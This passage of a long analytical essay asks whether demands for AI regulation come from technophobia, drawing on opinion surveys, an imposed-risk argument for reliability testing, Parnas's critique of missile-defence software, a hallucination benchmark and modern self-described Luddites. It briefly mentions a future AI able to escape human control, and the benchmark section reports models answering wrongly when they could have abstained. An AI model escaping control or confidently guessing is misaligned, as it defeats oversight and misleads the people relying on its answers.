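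Evidence of this sort is a good answer to the charge that these particular people reject modern technology, but not to the charge that they would hold AI back, which they admit and defend. It is also weak evidence about their followers. A campaign for a pause has good reason to accept anyone who supports it, including illustrators angry about copying, parents worried about chatbots and people who want to be rid of computers altogether. Someone who agrees with all of Glendinning's manifesto could consistently sign a petition for a pause. A critic who says that some campaigners dislike technology is therefore probably right, but would have to show it for each person.

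### What AI experts want

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, compared the views of 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024 with those of 1,013 AI experts surveyed between August and October. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and writing to those who lived in the United States.

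| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| More worried that government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

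Experts are more than three times as likely as the public to expect good things from AI, but the two groups are only a few points apart in wanting rules for it. The gap would be much larger if pessimism about AI produced the demand for rules.

The totals do not show which experts worry about weak regulation, but most of them cannot be experts who were more concerned than excited. Even if every expert in that group belonged to the 56%, they would make up only 15 points of it. The other 41 points, nearly three-quarters of the total, must come from experts who were excited or who felt equally excited and concerned. Since 38% gave the "equally" answer, the demand for stronger regulation could come mostly from people with mixed feelings, with enthusiasts contributing little. That would still count against the charge of technophobia, because having mixed feelings about a technology is not a phobia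 of it.

The experts also chose whether to reply, and Pew did not weight their answers to match the whole field. Some of the conferences covered policy and ethics as well as engineering, so not all of the experts necessarily build AI. The question did not specify any rules, so an expert who wants companies to report accidents could give the same answer as one who wants the government to license every large model. A companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), quotes an expert at a nonprofit who feared that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but thought that having no guardrails "is wild".

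Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Andreessen suggested that safety researchers warn about AI because their salaries depend on it. By the same reasoning, salaries may also affect the optimists' views.

Other surveys of specialists had similar results, though they are less representative. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which US voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, though the voters thought dangers to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than the experts did. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) analysed answers from 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, recruited through mailing lists and social media. Of the practitioners,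 64% opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without its owners' consent and 31% were in favour, while 90% of the public were opposed. The sample is small and the question concerned copyright rather than safety, but most of these practitioners evidently accept a restriction that would make their own work slower and more expensive.

*Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine* reports a survey in which 94% of respondents agreed fully or partly that relying too heavily on AI without enough validation could lead to harmful decisions. In the same survey, 81% agreed fully or partly that excessive regulation could hinder innovation, so at least three-quarters must have agreed with both statements. Support for the first was highest among people in medicine, 91% of whom agreed fully, and they were also more worried than average about over-regulation. It is hard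 to describe people as technophobes when they want AI to be validated but also worry that too much regulation could hold it back.

### Hope, worry and the public's wish for rules

To find out whether optimists want rules, it is better to look at individuals than to compare averages. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. About 42% saw developments in AI as a risk, 37% as an opportunity and 21% as both. When interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, 90% said yes. Cremaschi and colleagues then built a statistical model of how the answers depended on one another. In this model, whether someone saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained practically none of the variation in support for legal requirements. (There wasn't much variation to explain, with nine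 people in ten on the same side, but optimists must have been a large part of that majority.)

Fear did matter to whether people thought the European Union's planned AI law was strict enough. By the model's estimate, 48% of people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable thought the law was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Among people who called the law too strict, 73% still wanted some legal requirements. In Germany, at least, fear seems to have affected how strict people wanted the rules to be much more than whether they wanted any.

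Worry mattered more in a newer and much larger survey. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and support was strong in all seven countries. Other things being equal, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. But the most educated scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, so schooling made about as much difference as worry. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were also more supportive than those who did not. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the demand for regulation came from fear of the unfamiliar.

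Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in their aims and in who would make the rules. Respondents chose proposals meant to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. Those who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. People with high incomes, high education and professional jobs preferred it less strongly, though they were keener than others for governments rather than technology companies to make the rules. So the most educated people want regulation, but they value innovation more than others do when they have to choose between it and safety.

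In the United States, concern about AI has grown along with its use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Yet 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. By June 2026, according to Pew, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

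A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center had similar results. In it, 67% of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times and 57% expected it to benefit medical research, but majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little to regulate it. A public that mostly uses AI and expects it to help medical research may be wrong to want more regulation, but it isn't rejecting the technology.

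Survey figures on slowing AI down need more careful interpretation than figures on regulation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports a 2023 US survey in which 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". But only 49% of the same respondents said AI development was too fast, and 30% said its pace was fine. At least 22% of the sample must therefore have supported slowing AI development without saying it was too fast. People tend to agree with survey statements, and many have probably never thought about the matter before.

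The Future of Life Institute published a poll in October 2025 whose headline finding was that three-quarters of US adults want strong regulations on AI development, more like those for medicines than "self-regulation" by the industry. The figure is broadly in line with other surveys, but the institute campaigns for such rules and has a reason to prefer questions and headlines that make them look popular. Even a perfect poll on the same question would show how many people support regulation but not why, so this one adds little to the evidence about motives.

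### Measuring dislike of technology

A direct test of the technophobia charge must measure people's attitudes to both AI rules and new technology in general. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) reports a September 2023 survey of 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany that measured both. About 64% in Spain and 62% in Germany supported "much stricter regulatory oversight over safety of commercial artificial intelligence research". Respondents were also asked whether they were "skeptical to new inventions" and whether they had to see others use an invention before trying it themselves.

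Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, asked about AI itself instead of new inventions. They used the 2023 US survey of 1,099 adults to measure trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, and belief in danger, with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally". They compared both with support for slowing AI and for banning some advanced kinds, such as AI smarter than humans.

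The table gives the size of each link in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. A person one standard deviation above average in scepticism is more sceptical than about five people in six. A figure of +0.10 means that such a person's support for the demand is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than an average person's, after allowing for the other things the researchers measured.

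| Attitude | Demand | Link with support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of new inventions | Much stricter safety oversight | −0.11 in Spain, +0.06 in Germany | Vesely and Kim |
| Waits for others to try inventions first | Much stricter safety oversight | +0.15 in Spain, +0.12 in Germany | Vesely and Kim |
| Willing to share without expecting a return | Much stricter safety oversight | +0.13 in Spain, +0.11 in Germany | Vesely and Kim |
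| Distrusts AI technologies | Slowing AI; banning advanced AI | +0.18; +0.16 | Bullock and colleagues |
| Believes AI is dangerous | Slowing AI; banning advanced AI | +0.49; +0.59 | Bullock and colleagues |

Scepticism about new inventions hardly predicts support for safety oversight. In Germany the link was small enough to be due to chance. In Spain sceptics were slightly less keen on oversight, a result that surprised Vesely and Kim and that they advise treating with caution. The two questions about inventions overlap, and estimating the effect of one while holding the other constant can produce odd results. People who wait for others to try inventions first were more likely to support oversight in both countries, but generosity was linked to support almost as strongly. No single attitude explained more than 2% of the differences in support between people. Vesely and Kim note that measuring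 an attitude with a single question tends to make links look weaker than they are, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. They would have to be many times higher for general technophobia to explain why more than 60% of people want stricter oversight.

Job fears don't appear to be a hidden motive for supporting safety oversight either. People who expected AI to replace more of the workers in their own occupation were slightly less supportive of oversight, though in Spain the link was only marginally significant.

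The American results are better for the critics. Bullock and colleagues found a moderately strong link between distrust of AI technologies and support for restrictions, at 0.37 for a slowdown and 0.39 for bans, but taking beliefs about danger into account cut both figures by half or more. Much of the apparent effect of distrust therefore reflects the belief that AI is dangerous, which is by far the best predictor of support for restrictions.

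These correlations are consistent with both a phobia of AI and a reasoned judgement that it is dangerous. A critic can reply that the belief in the danger is itself the phobia, since someone terrified of flying also believes that planes are dangerous and would presumably tell a pollster so. But people who had calmly weighed the evidence and concluded that AI was dangerous would produce the same correlation, as would people who wanted stricter rules for a chemical plant after reading an inspector's report. To tell phobia from judgement, researchers would have to test whether people's beliefs about AI change when the evidence does.

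General dislike of technology does predict what people think of AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe work by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who measured "techno-skepticism" with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and found that it strongly predicted attitudes to the use of AI. *Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Associated Factors* reports a survey of nurses in China in which greater technophobia was associated with more negative attitudes to AI. Some of this hostility probably turns into support for a ban. But disliking AI is different from wanting rules for it, and a study that measures only dislike can't settle an argument about support for rules.

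People who see AI as risky do not necessarily oppose even its most alarming uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and found that those who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps these people thought their own country had better have a technology if it was dangerous. Or perhaps some of them called AI risky because they thought it was powerful, for good as well as harm.

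### Why the public and researchers may have different reasons

People more familiar with AI seem more likely to support mild demands but less likely to support strict ones. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, people who knew more about AI were more likely to say that it needs regulation. In the American survey, however, people who encountered AI more often were less likely to support slowing it down. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compares AI researchers with the public, similarly reports that members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI that could have experiences of its own. The studies measured different things, and using AI is not the same as understanding it. Still, critics have better grounds for suspecting that unfamiliarity contributes to the public's support for slowdowns and bans than to its support for regulation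 in general.

The same comparison gives a reason not to treat experts and the public as one movement. Among the public, religious people were more likely to support regulating these systems now and to support banning them, whereas religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage the systems' development. The two groups may well arrive at similar demands for different reasons. Evidence that many ordinary supporters of a ban dislike machines would not show why researchers signed the letters of 2015, and the researchers' fondness for computers does not show why other people want AI regulated.

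## The reply that reliability requirements stand whoever asks for them

Surveys suggest that many people who want rules for AI like technology, though some surely do not. Another reply to the neo-Luddite label is that their feelings about technology are irrelevant. On this view, whether someone should have to show that an AI system works depends on the risk it creates, so the demand would be just as sound if it came from a technophobe.

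### The argument from imposed risk

The reply rests on a claim about what people owe to those they endanger:

1. An AI system that can make harmful mistakes exposes people to a risk, and many of them have not agreed to it.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a risk they have not agreed to, unless one has reduced it to a level that one can justify to them and has shown that it is that low.
3. For an AI system, showing this takes evidence of how often it fails under the conditions in which people will depend on it.

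Therefore, whoever deploys the system owes those people evidence that it is reliable.

None of these statements is about the person asking for the evidence, so a critic who calls that person a neo-Luddite has not denied any of them. To reject the conclusion, the critic has to deny at least one of the statements.

The claim about consent is easiest to defend for people who have little choice. Pedestrians do not choose the software in a passing driverless car, and patients seldom choose the program that reads their scans. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has chosen to use it, though perhaps without knowing much about the risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that software companies typically make users click "Agree" on terms that disclaim any guarantee of reliability. This consent is weak because users cannot knowingly accept a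 failure rate that has never been measured.

The claim about justification comes from the ethics of risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who did much to develop the subject, starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. Taken strictly, this right would forbid almost everything, since even an ordinary driver endangers pedestrians a little. Hansson therefore allows people to be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A pedestrian puts up with some danger from cars and in return gets ambulances, deliveries and the freedom to drive. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses and so lets one person's profit outweigh another's injury.

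The deployer must also show that the risk is low, because exposing people to an unknown risk can wrong them even if it does no harm. Someone who fires a rifle into fog and hits nobody has still wronged the people who might have been standing there. A hospital that installs an untested system and happens to harm no one has done something similar.

Professional bodies in computing have adopted much the same duty. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the computer society of the engineers' association IEEE share a code of ethics under which software engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. The ACM's general code, revised in 2018, calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. The code also says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its owners should keep reassessing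 it in use or not deploy it. IEEE's own code puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Professional codes can be wrong, but these show that people who build computers for a living also call for safety and reliability.

### What a failure rate costs, and what it takes to show one

Suppose a system reads scans for a million patients, and each failure harms one of them. For each of three failure rates, the table shows how many patients would be harmed and how many trials a tester would need to run without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

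| Failure rate | Patients harmed per million | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 300,000 |

The last column uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p*. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher therefore has at most a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without failing.

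These numbers are minimums. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total instead of 30,000. A system must also be much more reliable than the standard requires to be likely to pass. One that failed once in 20,000 cases, half the failure rate the standard allows, would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

The trials must also resemble real use. Thirty thousand scans from one hospital's machine may be little guide to how the system performs at another hospital, and running the same scan 30,000 times adds no information after the first run. An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. If 2% of patients had an unusual anatomy, and the system failed on 5% of them and on no one else, its overall failure rate would still be 0.1%. That average would be hard to justify to those patients, so a reliability requirement has to state its conditions as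 well as its rate.

An AI enthusiast and a technophobe might want different failure rates, but once they agreed on one, these calculations would give them both the same number of trials.

### Parnas and the missile shield

A 1985 dispute over military software concerned what to do when realistic testing is impossible. Two years earlier, President Ronald Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was meant to do this by shooting down missiles in flight. Its computers would have to detect an attack, distinguish warheads from decoys and aim the weapons. According to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), the SDI office asked nine scientists to advise on the computing at $1,000 a day. One of them resigned on 28 June 1985.

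In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas published the eight short essays he had sent with his resignation. He wrote that his conclusions were not political and that, unlike many academic critics of SDI, he had not objected to defence work in the past. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he called Reagan's goal "laudable".

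Parnas began by explaining why software fails. In traditional engineering, a small change in a system's input usually causes a small change in its output, so an engineer can measure a few points and trust the range between them. Engineers can't rely on this with software, and a large program has far too many possible states to test. Programmers make software reliable by trial and error, fixing the faults they find in testing and in use. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires extensive tests on the ground and in flight, and bugs still turn up in battle.

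SDI's builders could not work this way. They could not know the enemy's missiles and decoys in advance or stage a realistic nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could repair the software. Parnas concluded that even if the builders succeeded, nobody would have good reason to believe they had. A country that could not trust its shield could not give up nuclear deterrence, so the shield would not achieve its purpose.

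Some defenders of SDI questioned their opponents' motives. *Statement on SDI* (1985), an unsigned draft in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, accuses colleagues of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to help "the anti-SDI cause". The accusation fits Parnas poorly, since he approved of the goal and gave up a well-paid position. But his point about testing would have been just as sound if he had been a lifelong pacifist.

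The drafts in McCarthy's files also contain reasons that bear on the question. *Computing for SDI* (1985) proposes simulated attacks more demanding than any real one, and mathematical proofs that parts of the program are correct. It cites AT&T's telephone switching software, which worked when the company turned it on even though nobody had tested it from end to end. Parnas objected that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and that nobody had a trustworthy specification to check the SDI software against. Engineers have since proved much larger programs correct, but they still need a specification. The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because no enemy was designing calls to defeat the exchange, and AT&T's engineers could fix a fault the next day. Some experts disagreed with Parnas. The official panel concluded in Eastport Study Group's *A Report to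 the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the software was feasible.

The best objection in McCarthy's files is that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." An attacker who expects to lose half his missiles may decide not to launch any. An imperfect missile defense could therefore add to deterrence but not replace it. How reliable a system has to be depends on what people intend to stop doing once they have it.

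Most AI systems are easier to test than SDI. A hospital can try a scan-reading program on thousands of old scans whose correct diagnosis doctors already know, and Parnas's reasoning would not rule out using the program once it had passed. His standard would be much harder to meet for a system whose worst failure nobody can safely reproduce in a test, such as a future AI able to escape human control. If no test could show such a system to be reliable, a reliability requirement would amount to a ban, and people who propose such a requirement should admit that.

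Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on developers to show that their AI will be safe whatever its capability, its use or how long it runs. He compares this to proving that a pit bull is safe to everyone, which he calls impractical, and says the best one can hope for is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. His standard for developers states no acceptable failure rate and no conditions, so no developer could ever meet it.

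### A requirement that anyone can check

Some reliability requirements are already easy to check. One is that an AI model should admit when it does not know something. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose business includes helping customers choose between models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models with questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are hard enough that only an expert is likely to know the answers. The model has no internet access or other tools, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because saying nothing is better than being wrong. A second AI model grades each response. When the question asks for the heating value of coal coke in certain units, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is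 incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

The October figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (both Artificial Analysis, 2026).

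| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, which is under 5% of all the questions. This share was 11% when Google's software let Carbon reason at length, but 4% at a medium setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

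A low rate does not make a model the best choice for every job. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% and be useless. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test. It answers 79% of questions correctly, and its net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it gets about 12% wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it gives about 21 more right answers than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones. A customer should prefer Carbon only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which might well be true of questions about drug doses but probably not of trivia questions.

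The test is also limited as evidence of safety, because many people use models that can look things up, and they mostly ask easier questions. It cannot establish very low error rates either. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so even if a model made no mistakes, the test would only show that it errs on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such questions. A hospital would need a larger test built from its own cases. But a buyer could already write a maximum guessing rate into a contract, and a supplier could meet it or not, whatever either of them thinks of technology.

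### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the idea because experiments support it. In the same way, a system might need 30,000 trials even if the person asking for them is motivated only by a horror of computers.

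People who dismiss safety demands often make this mistake. Yampolskiy collected words that critics have used for people worried about AI, including "luddite", "technophobic", "technopanic", "paranoid", "alarmism", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". These words describe a state of mind or express contempt, but they don't identify an error in anyone's estimate of a risk. Some of the critics who used them, such as Andreessen, also gave arguments.

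Perelman (2016) made a similar complaint about ITIF in *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, on the blog of the ACM magazine Ubiquity. He called ITIF's labelling *ad hominem* (aimed at the person instead of the argument). He agreed with ITIF that some popular alarms, such as those about vaccines, are unsubstantiated or bogus, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors. He also asked whether supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were "mere Luddites".

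This reply is right about the label but unfair to ITIF's case. Perelman took ITIF to presume that all innovation is good, but Atkinson's argument depends only on the weaker claim that AI is very beneficial and the alarm about it excessive. Perelman also did some of what he objected to. He suggested that ITIF might be trying to please the few technology companies that he said provide most of its money, and he remarked that, as far as he knew, Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science or technology. Neither point, even if true, shows whether doomsday talk is reducing research budgets.

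Schlack (2016), in *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, avoided this mistake. She left open whether Atkinson's camp was honest, self-serving or both, and objected that it was trying to shut down discussion of what these technologies might do. Her objection may be wrong, but it does not depend on guessing anyone's motives.

### When motives do count

Motives can still matter. Someone who learns that the clock they read had stopped no longer has a reason to believe the time it showed, although that time may be correct. Similarly, much of what people believe about AI comes from other people's statements, and the speakers' motives can affect how far to trust those statements.

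Often people have no practical way to check a claim and must decide whether to trust whoever makes it. In 1986 few readers could judge whether the SDI software was feasible, so it was reasonable for them to consider who stood to gain from each answer. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, said he had felt the public was being misled. He had also given up $1,000 a day, which is some evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right. A company that says its system fails once in 10,000 cases but keeps the data secret is also asking for trust, and its interest in selling the system is a good reason to trust it less. That interest matters much less if the company lets outsiders repeat the test.

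Yampolskiy makes this point about the AI industry. He recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about climate change despite knowing better. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on AI will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe. This is a good reason not to let developers be the only judges of their own systems, but it does not refute anything they say, and some of them warn about AI themselves.

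The same caution applies to people who warn about AI for a living. Andreessen made this charge, and his firm invests in AI companies. Where neither side offers anything readers can check, they have some reason to discount both his assurance that AI cannot want to kill anyone and a safety researcher's estimate that it probably will. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the same debate, reject the idea that safety work is a scheme to collect money. They say humanity would be better off if safety proved easy and the researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but the accusation was about what is good for the researchers. They also write that they cannot "in good faith" comment on whether sceptics have hidden motives, although their introduction promised to "implicitly reveal" those motives.

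A person's motives can also be a reason to suspect that they may have selected the evidence. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If its developer ran that test 20 times, there would be a 64% chance of at least one perfect result to publish. The published numbers would all be accurate, but the conclusion would be worthless. Campaigners can mislead people just as easily. At the same failure rate, a system used on a million patients a year would harm about 100 of them, so a critic could publish about two true stories of harm every week without mentioning the other 999,900 patients. The remedy in both cases is for the two sides to agree on the test in advance and publish every result.

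Some people would hold their belief whatever the facts were. Someone who would call a system dangerous even after it passed every test gives others no information about the system by saying so, and neither does an investor who would call it safe after any number of accidents. Andreessen was right to ask people who fear a catastrophe what would prove them wrong, and it is fair to ask him what kind of accident would convince him that AI development needs rules. Yampolskiy has a similar problem when he writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If he treats every informed sceptic as ignorant or biased, no expert's disagreement can count against him. He also says that votes do not settle scientific facts, but elsewhere cites open letters signed by thousands of practitioners as proof of a consensus.

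A reliability requirement can reveal this kind of belief because it commits the person to a number. Suppose a campaigner asks for 30,000 trials without a failure, gets them, and then asks for 300,000. There may be a good reason, such as a plan to use the system on ten times as many patients. If there is none, and the campaigner raises the number again after the next success, critics have evidence that no result would satisfy the campaigner. They would then be right to stop treating the demand as a request for evidence, though the original 30,000 trials would still have been worth running.

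### The harm of delay

The strongest objection to the argument from imposed risk is that withholding a good system also harms people without their consent. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives. A duty to provide evidence of reliability does not settle how reliable the system must be.

Suppose that hospitals treat a million patients a year, that doctors reading scans without AI make a harmful mistake with 1% of them, or 10,000, and that an AI system would make one with 0.1%, or 1,000. A regulator insists on 0.01%, which takes the developer an extra year to reach. The delay harms 9,000 people who would have been fine. The better system then harms 900 fewer patients a year than the version the regulator refused, so it takes ten years to make up for the wait. If the doctors had made harmful mistakes with only 0.15% of patients, the delay would have harmed 500 people, and the improvement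 would have made up for it in about seven months. The right standard therefore depends heavily on what people would use instead. The developer might also have reached 0.01% just as quickly with the earlier version already in hospitals, in which case waiting would have gained nothing.

So a supporter of strict standards cannot just point to the 1,000 patients the system would harm. But the argument for speed also depends on evidence of how often the system fails. Nobody can say that releasing it would spare 9,000 patients without knowing that it fails only 0.1% of the time. If it failed 2% of the time, it would harm twice as many people as the doctors do. When Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI causes deaths, he assumes that the systems would work well enough to prevent them.

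A test for this purpose can be short. By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a failure are enough to show that a system fails less often than doctors who fail 1% of the time. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass such a test about three times in four. Hospitals could then introduce the system gradually, with doctors checking its work, and collect the remaining evidence from real cases. Parnas thought software mostly becomes reliable through this sort of use.

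Hansson's approach also considers who is harmed, which totals leave out. The machine may harm different patients than the doctors would have. If nearly all its mistakes affect people with an unusual anatomy, the change makes them worse off while helping everyone else, and a lower total gives them no reason to accept it. The hospital could send their scans to a doctor instead, but only if someone had tested the system on enough such patients to discover the problem.

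## People who accept the name Luddite

Some critics of AI accept the name Luddite. They object to who owns AI, whose work it replaces and who decides where it is used, so they could oppose even a system that never made a mistake. They reject the assumption behind reliability requirements that a system may be used once it passes its test.

Brian Merchant is the best known of the people who accept the name. Merchant (2023), in *I've always loved tech. Now, I'm a Luddite*, mentions that he test-drove the first Tesla, lived on Soylent shakes for a month and wrote a book about the iPhone. In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, he recalls that he and his colleagues kept getting "charges of being Luddites" when they reported anything critical about technology. He published a history of the original Luddites, also called *Blood in the Machine*, in 2023, and writes a newsletter of the same name.

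### Whom the machines serve

Merchant told Robinson (2024), in *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, that Luddism is about "questioning who machinery serves". The Luddites said they opposed machinery "hurtful to commonality", and Merchant thinks the phrase still works as a standard. A machine can produce more cloth while moving money and control from the workers to the machine's owner. The workers never agreed to this, and the owner could have arranged things differently, so the workers are entitled to object to the arrangement even if they don't object to the machine.

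His best example is a device that would have counted the threads in a piece of cloth, so that workers could prove the cloth's quality. It was about as close as the textile trade came to a reliability test. The workers, supposedly enemies of machinery, asked for it, but their employers did not want it because they would have had to pay higher wages for good cloth.

Merchant applies the same standard to present-day technology. He can imagine a ride-hailing app owned by its drivers, and an image generator trained on the work of artists who were told what it was for, agreed to it and were paid. He does not expect today's companies to build either. He also doubts that AI has to work well to hurt people, since a manager can threaten to replace staff with a program that does their job badly. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), he writes that AI has so far mostly made workers miserable instead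 of replacing tens of millions of them.

The argument is weakest on customers. Bateman and Merchant (2026), in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, discuss translation, where a good program would help millions of people who could never afford an interpreter. Merchant is happy with that if it creates a new market, such as tourists ordering ramen in Japan. Where the program competes with working translators, he says he doesn't have the answer, but that things will turn out better if workers have a real say in how the technology is introduced. However, a vote among translators would leave out the interests of people who need a cheap translation. Asked for times when a society got this right, Merchant names the American car factories of sixty or seventy years ago and concedes that industrial history mostly "goes one way".

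Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University in Australia, reached much the same position earlier. In *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021), he stresses that the Luddites spared some machines and smashed others in the same building, depending on how each owner treated his workers. He also notes that the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine they attacked, had been in use for more than a century. He wants public institutions to manage data as a collective good and antitrust action to break up the largest technology companies. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, people also need to know when to take machines apart and whether to rebuild them for new purposes or destroy them for good.

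In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), Gavin Mueller addresses his fellow Marxists, many of whom had welcomed automation as a step towards socialism. He argues that workers have usually had good reason to slow automation down, and that resisting machines helped them organise. Sadowski quotes him as wanting to "recover the voices from past movements" so that current movements can use them.

### Taking machines apart to learn from them

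In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed Luddism as a method of inquiry. He thought people were so used to large technical systems that they no longer saw how much they had arranged their lives around them. A group could find out by agreeing to do without a system for a while, or by not repairing one that had broken. They would see what they missed and which habits had existed only to suit the system, then decide whether to bring it back and in what form.

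In an experiment like Winner's, a newspaper might switch off its AI transcription for a month and learn that reporters ask better questions when they take their own notes, or only that they finish work later. Because the experiment could show that the machine is worth keeping, it is the version of Luddism closest to a safety demand. But a reliability test examines the system, whereas Winner wanted to examine the people who had come to depend on it.

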